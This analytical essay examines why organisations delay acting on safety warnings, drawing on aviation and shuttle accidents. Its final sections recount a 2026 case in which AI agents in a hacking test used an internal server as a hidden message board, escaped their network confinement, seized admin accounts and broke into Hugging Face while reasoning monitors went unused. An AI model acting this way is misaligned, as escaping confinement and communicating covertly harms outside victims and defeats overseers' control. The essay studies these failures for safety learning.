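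These findings conflict with the survey less than they seem to. Bienefeld and Grote asked about each occasion on which someone might have spoken, whereas Noort and colleagues counted an accident as having safety voice if anyone raised any danger. If a crew kept quiet about nine worries and mentioned a tenth, the accident would still be counted as having safety voice. Some warnings also came too late to be useful. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds just before the aircraft hit them.

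Recordings from accidents alone also can't show how well speaking up works, because they leave out the flights where it prevented a crash. In an invented example, crews face 10,000 dangerous moments and speak up in 9,900 of them. If one in 100 of those moments ends in a crash, there are 99 crashes. If crews stay silent in the other 100 and one in ten ends in a crash, there are 10 more. Crews would have spoken up in 91% of the crashes, even though speaking up cut the risk of a crash from one in ten to one in 100.

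A cockpit transcript doesn't show whether a pilot who said nothing was worried. Older recorders kept only the last half hour of sound, so they would have no record of a concern raised earlier in the flight. A captain who acted on a warning without speaking might appear to have ignored it. The recordings are good evidence that speaking up often isn't enough, but they don't show how many accidents speaking up has prevented.

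### Procedures for speaking up

Around 1980, airlines began training crews in what is now called crew resource management (CRM). It teaches pilots to share information, check each other's actions and question decisions, and captains to invite questions. For example, a captain might tell a new first officer before departure to speak up about anything that looks wrong.

Graded assertiveness gives junior staff a series of increasingly direct statements. In the version quoted in *Speaking Up?*, a first officer expresses concern, then says they are uncomfortable, and finally says the situation is unsafe. If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer takes over the aircraft. This lets a first officer start politely without having to think of firmer wording under stress. However, each step takes time, and Kalitta's flight engineer had little of it.

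The two-challenge rule limits how many times someone raises a concern before acting. In its original aviation form, if one pilot doesn't respond to two challenges, the other assumes that their colleague is incapacitated and takes control. Hospitals have adapted the rule so that staff who have raised a concern twice without a proper answer go to someone more senior. Both versions require juniors to have permission in advance to override or bypass the person in charge, which they often lack.

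When a speaker uses a fixed emergency word, the listener must act and doesn't have to judge the speaker's tone. "Mayday" signals grave and immediate danger. Since 2012 the international aviation rules have also had two terms for low fuel, the situation Avianca 52 was in. "Minimum fuel" means that any further delay may use up the reserve, and a pilot says "Mayday fuel" to declare an emergency. Such terms don't help if nobody says them to the controller, as happened on Avianca 52, where the captain twice asked for an emergency word that already existed.

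### Does the training work?

The evidence from simulators is mixed. In 2009, May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule between two simulated cases, and the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second. Practice might explain some of the improvement, as the study had no untrained comparison group. In 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a workshop that taught practising anaesthetists to speak up. Those who attended it before a simulated operation spoke up no more than those who hadn't yet attended.

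Changing how leaders behave may be more promising. Noort and colleagues cite simulations in which juniors spoke up more when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) analysed how crews respond to concerns and argue that engaging with a concern helps the crew reach an accurate shared understanding of the danger. This is a plausible account of how listening could prevent accidents, but they did not measure how many it prevents.

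Evidence on real accidents is thin. In the cockpit recordings, crews listened better after about 1981, when CRM was starting, but a smaller share of their remarks raised a danger. Noort and colleagues suggest that crews don't need to repeat a warning to pilots who listen the first time, or that CRM prevented the accidents in which crews would have spoken up most. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is also reasonable to think that the training did little to help crews speak up. Airlines also adopted CRM at different times, and flight engineers, the third crew members, gradually disappeared from cockpits over the same period. The changes over time appeared mainly in countries where people accept unequal power less readily.

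South Korean airlines changed much else in the years when they introduced this kind of training, so their improved safety record doesn't show how much the training helped. *Speaking Up?* repeats a popular argument that credits the training. Researchers at the LSE have developed a tool called EARS to rate how people respond to safety concerns. Airlines could use it to compare how people listen before and after training, preferably on ordinary flights as well as those that crashed.

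### Which delay each remedy shortens

An organisation needs to know whether its staff are failing to recognise problems, keeping quiet about them or raising them without effect, because the remedies differ.

| Remedy | Interval it should shorten | How |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people for separate judgements | Detection to recognition | Calm colleagues have less influence |
| Naming one person to answer each alarm | Recognition to report | Nobody can assume that someone else will report it |
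| Graded assertiveness | Recognition to report | A junior can start politely and has firmer words ready |
| Training leaders to listen | Report to decision | The listener responds to the first warning; juniors may also report sooner |
| Fixed emergency words | Report to decision | The listener doesn't have to guess how urgent the message is |
| Two-challenge rule | Report to decision | An unanswered concern passes to someone else who can act |

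The two-challenge rule can also shorten the time from decision to containment in a cockpit, because the first officer has a second set of controls. None of these procedures establishes what should happen when a manager has heard and understood the concern and asked for more proof.

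## Who has to prove what: organisations that already held the warning data

A manager who has understood a concern but still doubts it will usually ask for more proof. Whether the activity continues until somebody settles the question depends on who has to supply that proof. It stops if the person who wants to continue must show that continuing is safe, but with the same evidence it carries on if the person who wants to stop must show danger.

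This burden of proof matters only in uncertain cases, but most suspected incidents are uncertain at first. Suppose engineers put the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and a better estimate would take a week. The activity stops for that week if the rule requires 99% confidence that it is safe, but continues if the rule requires 95% confidence that it is dangerous.

Each rule also implies how bad one error is compared with the other, even if nobody intended it to. Under the action threshold formula, F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a needless stop and M is the harm from the accident, waiting for a 95% probability of danger makes sense only if the needless stop is 19 times as bad as the accident. Few managers would defend that ratio. They may still ask for that much proof, because a careful engineer normally expects strong evidence before accepting a claim, and "this is dangerous" sounds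 like a claim in a way that carrying on as usual doesn't.

Complex machines produce small anomalies all the time, and nobody can fully prove that such a machine is safe. An organisation that demanded proof of safety after every anomaly would hardly operate, so it has to choose in advance which signs shift the burden of proof to those who say the machine is safe. A breach of a design requirement is an obvious candidate.

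### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The foam was roughly two feet long and moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle, according to a teaching case based on the official investigation (NASA, 2013). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage.

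The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. According to the investigators' account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the first of three requests went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to ask for military images and agreed to look into it. Rodney Rocha, who jointly led the engineers assessing the damage, made another request by email on 21 January.

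On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, cancelled the enquiries to the military about getting images of the shuttle. She had asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the images, and nobody said they did, but her question did not reach the engineers who wanted them. Managers also worried that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would take time from the mission, and some believed that nobody could repair serious damage.

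Rocha's team learned that it would have to show a "mandatory" need for images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this put the engineers in an impossible position, because they needed the images to assess the damage but had to use their assessment to show that they needed the images. They also had to show that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally expected engineers to show that a flight was safe.

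Without photographs, the team relied partly on a computer model based on tests with far smaller debris. On 24 January the team reported that its analysis had uncertainties but indicated no danger to the flight, and the managers accepted this. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

The belief that nothing could be done mattered because no evidence of danger, however strong, would justify acting if acting couldn't prevent any harm. But nobody tested this belief during the flight. In a later study for the investigators, NASA found that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. The photographs might not have shown the hole, and a rescue might have failed, but taking the photographs would have taken very little effort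 by comparison.

### How a defect comes to seem normal

Managers doubted the danger partly because foam had struck shuttles before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines both why managers dismissed this strike and why NASA kept flying with a known foam problem. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Foam came off anyway, but the shuttles landed safely, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. The Board also found that pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time had encouraged managers to keep flying after a significant foam strike in October 2002.

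The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 shuttle accident. Engineers find an anomaly that the design was supposed to rule out, study it, see what looks like a safety margin, and accept it. When it recurs without doing harm, they no longer treat it as an anomaly, and a slightly worse case is only a small step beyond what they have already accepted.

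In the Challenger case, the anomaly was damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which engineers first saw in 1981. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company withdrew its objection. Some of those present later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

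A harmless outcome is some evidence that a defect is safe, but it is a mistake to conclude too much from a few of them. The Board counted six earlier flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank. If each such loss had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a 53% chance that all six flights survived. NASA therefore could not tell from its record whether the defect was safe or would destroy a shuttle about one time in ten.

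Unlike the cry-wolf effect, normalisation does not depend on false alarms. The foam strikes were real and NASA recorded them correctly, but its managers learned to regard the defect as harmless. Staff anywhere, including in an AI laboratory, might make the same mistake after explaining away a series of odd alerts. To correct NASA's mistake, somebody would have had to ask for new proof of safety each time, even though the shuttles kept returning safely, because better sensors would not have changed how managers interpreted the strikes.

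### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

The helicopter was following a charted path called Route 4, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter over the river's eastern bank at 200 feet, the maximum for that part of the route, would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. Further from the bank, the gap would have been even smaller. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor twice reported having the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively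 identified it. The helicopter was also above the maximum height, partly because of altimeter errors that the Army had not properly explained to its pilots.

Several organisations already held records of close encounters between helicopters and airliners at the airport.

| Record | Period | Close encounters | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 among 16,116 reports | The airline whose jet crashed and the unions saw no raised risk |
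| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 among 172,518 reports | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed such reports but missed the risk |
| Separation data for commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Nobody actively monitored them |
| Radar tracks on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | The FAA had not used them to count encounters |
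| Automatic risk alerts | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | FAA reviewers classed none as a near collision |

In 85 of the 15,214 encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and less than 200 feet vertically. That is about one in 11,000 of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period. (The NTSB prints a percentage half this size, which doesn't match its own counts.)

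Part of the problem was that the organisations did not recognise the danger. FAA staff reviewed the automatic alerts one at a time and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule if a pilot had properly accepted visual separation. The Army collected no safety data from its helicopters' flights and took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

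The NTSB found that air traffic control staff had repeatedly raised concerns before the collision. There is some evidence that control tower staff had identified the site of the later collision as a danger spot and had proposed changes to the helicopter charts. The FAA's air traffic organisation resisted, and little came of the proposals.

Anyone who wanted to change the route had to justify the change, while the FAA could keep the route without justifying it. FAA rules called for an annual review, which might have corrected this by requiring the agency to justify the route each year. The FAA could not produce any record of such a review for the Washington chart. After the collision, the FAA restricted the airspace at once and removed that part of the route from the charts within about six weeks.

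The NTSB's probable cause included the placement of the route, the failure to review it and the failure to act on recommendations. It also included errors by the helicopter crew and the control tower, and heavy reliance on visual separation, which the NTSB said had undergone a "gradual normalization".

### UPS Flight 2976

UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, crashed just after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. Its left engine had come off, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The three crew and 12 people on the ground died. (The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* from January 2026 gives 11 deaths on the ground, because one of the injured died later.)

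The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but its staff described the physical sequence at a hearing in May 2026. Metal fatigue cracked the outer ring of a bearing in the pylon's rear mount, and then the lugs holding the mount cracked and broke. According to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*, investigators found nine earlier reports from operators, covering ten fractured rings on other MD-11s. Records showed that Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's original manufacturer, had formally reviewed only two of these reports through its safety process and judged that neither case endangered flight.

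Boeing had written to operators about the fractures in 2008 and revised the letter in 2011 to describe a redesigned bearing (Cargo Facts). Boeing's view was that a failed bearing "would not result in a safety of flight condition", according to an NTSB summary quoted by FlightGlobal. Operators do not have to follow advice in such a letter. UPS told the hearing that it had updated its maintenance manual after the first letter and decided that the revision required nothing more (Insurance Journal, 2026). UPS never required the detailed inspections that Boeing had recommended, Funk (2026) reports.

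Boeing also shifted the burden of proof to operators when it classed the fault as no danger to flight. A UPS engineer who wanted to remove engines and inspect the bearings would have had to argue against the manufacturer. The structure's classification made contrary evidence harder to find, too. A safety engineer who has worked at Boeing explains in AVweb's *Guest Post* that the MD-11's pylon lugs counted as secondary structure, meaning parts whose failure should not be catastrophic. Operators generally inspect such parts less often. After the crash, inspectors found displaced rings on three more UPS MD-11s and one DC-10, an older aircraft of similar design.

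The ten earlier fractures were weak evidence that the fault was harmless. If each had a one in 20 chance of bringing down an aircraft, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the ten caused a crash. The evidence is probably even weaker than this calculation suggests, because mechanics who found a broken ring would presumably have replaced it before it could do more damage.

Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk, but responsibility is still in dispute. UPS says it relied on Boeing's incorrect assessment. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed. Guzzetti also said that the original manufacturer had called failure of this ring a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he is right,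 the NTSB may have to explain why Boeing judged it less serious in 2011 in its final report, which it expected to publish in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Were the warnings visible beforehand?

After a disaster, one warning stands out because everyone knows what followed, but at the time it was one of many, and most of the others came to nothing. A manager who had acted on all of them might have stopped work every week. On this view, the Columbia, Washington and Louisville cases show only that investigators can find a warning once they know where to look.

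The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying this problem in the 1970s. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls being strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed commanders for missing signals "buried in noise" before the attack.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, people read about little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the background. Each of the other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, though for most groups this was untrue. People who read only the background gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told an outcome also changed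 which facts in the account seemed relevant.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated how much they would have known. In the third, people overestimated how much others had known. Telling an accident investigator to ignore the outcome may therefore not be enough.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications, including one by Seda and colleagues (2025), and one success. The success was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people. But the objection would still matter even if hindsight bias were small, because accident investigations, like the cockpit recordings from crashes, leave out cases where nothing went wrong.

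To answer the objection, investigators need to count all the similar signals, including the harmless ones. They can also look for requests people made before anyone knew the outcome, and for standards the organisation had set in advance and failed to meet. A stricter test would give independent experts the records of many past cases, with the outcomes removed, and see whether they pick out the ones that ended badly.

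Washington has the best counts, and some of them support the objection. Between February 2020 and February 2025, airliners near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. An analyst using this measure would have had little reason to single out the airport. However, collision-avoidance systems give no such instructions below about 900 feet, and the helicopter route crossed the approach to runway 33 below that height. Counts of close encounters would be a better guide, but the FAA had no standard definition for comparing them across airports. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA create a definition and a public database.

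The FAA's decision was about the route, so it had to consider the 85 closest encounters together. None ended in a collision, and a reviewer who judged each one separately could reasonably have called it harmless. But if each encounter that close had a one in 2,000 chance of ending in a collision, then at the recorded rate of about 26 a year, the chance of at least one collision in ten years would be about 12%. Closing part of a helicopter route while jets used one runway would have been a small disruption compared with that risk, provided that police and medical helicopters had another way through. The 75-foot gap and the missing annual reviews could also have been found before the accident without picking one encounter out of thousands.

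The engineers' requests for images are the best answer to the objection in Columbia's case, because the engineers made them without knowing how the flight would end. Foam strikes in general would have been a poor warning, since the Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, but the engineers had singled out this strike as unusually large. The Board's count of at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, which Spaceflight Now also reproduces, is weaker evidence, because nobody could have known at the time that they were missing anything. Spaceflight Now's list includes the Board's finding that information available during the flight was adequate to determine the strike's effect. That finding calls for the same caution, because the Board reached it after months of investigation.

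The objection is hardest to answer for UPS 2976. The ten earlier fractures all involved the part that later failed, so they can't show whether that part stood out from the other faults Boeing was assessing. If Boeing wrongly classed one fault as harmless out of 1,000 it had classed that way, its process might have been fairly good, but one out of 20 would suggest a poor process. The 1980 bulletin could be more useful than either count, because it would show that engineers had recognised the danger 45 years before the crash.

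## Delays inside AI laboratories in 2026

People in the organisations involved in the Columbia, Washington and Louisville accidents had warning signs beforehand. So did people at OpenAI before its AI agents (AI models that work through tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. Most of the delay before the break-in therefore came after the first of these observations.

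Nearly all the public evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so their study did not cover the decisions made in May and June. The dates and times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI published that report in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), so it had legal reasons to word its admissions carefully.

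| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What OpenAI did | Distance from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that ended either | About 6½ weeks before |
| 27 June | Responders had traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | Let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Responders had found that someone had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline and began repairs | 6 days before |
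| 7 July | Leaders knew about the takeover but not the message board | Restarted the hacking tests | 4 days before |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an AI agent | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | 6 days after |
| 19 July | An alert had shown unusual activity on internal servers | Began stopping the tests 5½ hours later | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Both companies had found the same stolen credentials | Recognised that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 days after |

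### The sighting in late May

Many of OpenAI's training tasks and tests ran in a closed environment. Agents there could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, but many were not supposed to reach the internet or talk to each other. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May some had also used it to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the internet access.

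Detection was fairly quick, coming about two weeks after the first note and apparently within days of the first internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next. Its members may have thought the behaviour was a curiosity, told a manager who took it no further, or had nobody obvious to tell. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, but this is true only in the sense that some employees knew.

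In the closest earlier case, aid workers at the Thai camp reported an outbreak through the wrong channels. More surveillance might not have helped OpenAI in May either.

The team had time to report what it had seen without stopping anything. There was time to spend a week finding out how agents were reaching the internet, because the break-in was still more than six weeks away. OpenAI could also have removed the shared login that let agents write to the server, as it did in July.

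An early report might have been unusually valuable because OpenAI soon began training a new model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for this "highly persistent" model to 11 June. The model apparently carried out most of the later break-in, and during training it could read notes that earlier models had left. OpenAI's review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply in one of the training runs used to produce the model. If somebody had closed the message board in the 16 days between 26 May and 11 June, the model might have had less opportunity to learn this behaviour. But OpenAI also found agents improvising other channels during training, so closing this one might only have reduced the problem.

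### The decision on 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries a series of connections to find which will open. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. They found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

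OpenAI's staff responded to the alarm, investigated it and found its true source, so this doesn't look like the cry-wolf effect. Finding the source seems to have reassured them, but knowing which test the activity came from did not establish that it was safe. Boeing likewise knew which MD-11 bearing was breaking and misjudged the danger. The pilots of Swissair 111 also settled on a familiar explanation within two minutes, but unlike OpenAI's staff they had the wrong one.

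A longer check might have changed the advice. On the evening of 26 June, agents had created two administrator accounts on the server, and responders seem to have discovered this kind of access only on 5 July. The staff could also have paused the test while they looked, since a paused test can usually run again later.

The action threshold can be used to work out what the advice implied. If staff had put the chance that the agents would harm an outsider at one in 20, letting the test run would have made sense only if that harm was less than 19 times as bad as a needless stop. At one in 1,000, the limit would have been 999 times. Both probabilities are invented, and OpenAI has not published any estimates its staff made. A stop may also have been more disruptive than it sounds, because OpenAI said after the break-in that it was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company.

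Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's postmortem includes almost none of the employees' reasoning. This omission makes the decision hard to judge. The staff may have considered the danger and thought it small, or assumed that a hacking test would set off alarms. It is also unclear whether they had the authority to order a stop or could only recommend one.

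OpenAI wrote that stopping "was not required", which suggests that the person who wanted to stop had to justify it. NASA's engineers similarly had to show a "mandatory" need for photographs of Columbia's wing. However, the inference about OpenAI rests heavily on one phrase, which the company published two months after the event.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, and responders soon found that somebody had taken control of the server. They shut it down the same day and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

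OpenAI could therefore act quickly, at least when the problem had already interrupted its own work. Taking a broken server offline caused little further disruption. On 27 June, a stop would have interrupted a working test to protect outsiders who had not yet been harmed. The earlier calculations showed how this kind of imbalance can raise the threshold for acting, though there is no direct evidence that the on-call staff thought this way.

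When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report. The on-call responders had known about the board eight days earlier, and a different team had seen it in May. On this account the leaders, like the controllers who took over Avianca 52, had only part of the information. By 5 July OpenAI's employees had between them observed internet access, coordination among agents and the takeover of a server, but nothing in the published account suggests that any one person knew all of this.

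The repair also made the remaining problem harder to see. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. Anyone who checked that afternoon would reasonably have thought the fix had worked. The Kegworth pilots were falsely reassured in the same way when the shaking eased.

At 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet by another route. By that afternoon they had a new message board made from folder names.

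OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests off for longer. It had preserved the old server's storage, which should have contained many of the agents' notes, so someone could have read them before deciding whether a restart was safe. An agent taking control of a server that was meant to confine it is a very clear breach of a design requirement. The rule that such a breach shifts the burden of proof would have required anyone who wanted to restart the tests to show that the agents had no other way to escape.

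The July repair failed quickly, which also suggests that stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had then fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted two days later, the agents would quite possibly have found another route, and the break-in might have come sooner. OpenAI's conditions for restarting probably mattered more than the date of its first stop.

### From the break-in to the link

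The agents got confidential data out of Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Detection was the weak point during this period. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had not applied it to these tests, much as the space above the Swissair cockpit had no smoke detector.

OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too high, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to help the monitors recognise this sort of behaviour. An extra day is also short compared with the six weeks after the sighting in May. Whoever received the alert would still have had to take it more seriously than the on-call staff took the one on 27 June.

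Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. Twelve days before that, OpenAI's responders had found a server takeover by what turned out to be the company's own agents, and hacking tests had since resumed. OpenAI could have searched its records for traffic to Hugging Face. That check is obvious in hindsight, but may have been less so to the employee managing its Hugging Face account. Still, there can't have been many organisations with agents capable of such an attack, so OpenAI had some reason to check whether its own were responsible.

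An earlier link would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack, but it might have protected OpenAI, whose agents did further damage on 19 July. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. They then took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account before the first stops, which came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. A half-hour confirmation deadline, like the one OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe alerts, could have prevented much of this if staff had been able to shut down the tests promptly.

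Investigators connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server while investigating.

After that, OpenAI went further, and by 23 July it reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family. By late August it had also paused some training of models meant for release.

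OpenAI could also act on odd behaviour that had not led to a break-in, at least by publishing it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that on 20 July the company disclosed alignment problems in another model it was using internally.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". The later report only partly supports this. The team discovered the agents' attack on OpenAI's own servers, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn that the same agents had attacked Hugging Face.

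Two OpenAI employees gave a fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Forlini (2026) reported from that talk, in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, that OpenAI had found the messages in early July and then taken away the agents' ability to post. Willison built his timeline from a video of the same talk. The timeline includes neither the May sighting nor the 27 June alert, and it places OpenAI's deletion of the messages after the outage.

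According to the August report, staff had seen the board twice before the outage, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know the board existed and erased it by accident. If so, they had no reason to check whether it had come back. The other accounts give the impression that staff first noticed the board in July, dealt with it and were then outmanoeuvred.

The earlier version may simply reflect what investigators knew at the time or what fitted into a short talk. Either way, it would have led other laboratories to focus on better technical barriers rather than on their reporting channels. The report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should" have.

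OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices behind its response. On 16 September it introduced a process for employees to report suspected misalignment (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The process would give a team like the one in May a way to report its concern, but it doesn't explain what happened to the concern in May. That explanation would be more useful to other laboratories than another description of the new process.

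### Two employees who wrote to executives

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the agents went out of control, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to a computer-generated summary printed with the article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

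These employees spoke up, apparently without hinting. Assertiveness training would not have helped them, because their concern had reached people with the power to act. The executives' answer recalls the schedule pressure at NASA before the loss of Columbia.

The emails are stronger evidence than later recollections because the reporters saw the messages themselves. The gap they described also seems to have been real, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its reasoning monitors had not covered the tests that led to the break-in. But the emails expressed a general worry about monitoring rather than a suspected incident, so the executives had no particular run to stop. They could still have extended the monitoring or delayed the riskiest tests.

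It would also help to know how many other warnings the executives received, since hindsight makes the ones that came true easy to pick out. Setting these two warnings aside looks careless if the executives received three about monitoring that year, but it is easier to understand if they received 300 about all kinds of dangers.

### Other laboratories

Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also names Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and says all three companies reported incidents months after they happened. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives more precise dates for Anthropic.

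| Case | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents passed work files to each other through the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |
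| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 8 to 10 days |

The Hugging Face case has by far the shortest gap, but the victim had announced the break-in before OpenAI identified itself. The uploaded files caused much less harm, and OpenAI had less reason to hurry. These gaps are therefore a poor measure of how seriously each company takes a warning.

For escalation, the date an employee first noticed the behaviour matters more than the date of publication. A company that publishes an incident after five months may have discovered it the week before or known about it all along. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes another OpenAI case, citing a Reuters report that the company's agents had hijacked a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI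 replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Neither Axios nor the Indian Express lists a case at Google. Google may have had none, or may have had one that it didn't notice or disclose. A laboratory that searches its old records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so for now the laboratory with the longest list could easily be the one that searched most thoroughly.

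### Where the aviation comparison breaks down

Staff running a hacking test expect the agents to hack, so a port sweep during ExploitGym is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Even a little smoke in a cockpit is more informative, because pilots don't expect any. An alarm designed for settings where port sweeps are unusual will be of little use during such a test.

Signal detection theory suggests looking for signs that harmless tests rarely produce. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of hacking tests contain agents that will escape. If port sweeps occur in 90% of those tests and 60% of the others, a sweep raises the probability of an escape only from 1% to about 1.5%. If agents from separate tests leave each other messages in half of the dangerous tests and 1% of the harmless ones, finding such messages raises it from 1% to about 34%. On 27 June the responders had found both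 signs, and the messages were probably more informative.

OpenAI has not said how many alerts its hacking tests normally produced, or how many of them staff had cleared before 27 June. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the predictive value of that alert or tell whether staff had gradually come to accept agents going outside their assigned targets, as NASA came to accept foam strikes.

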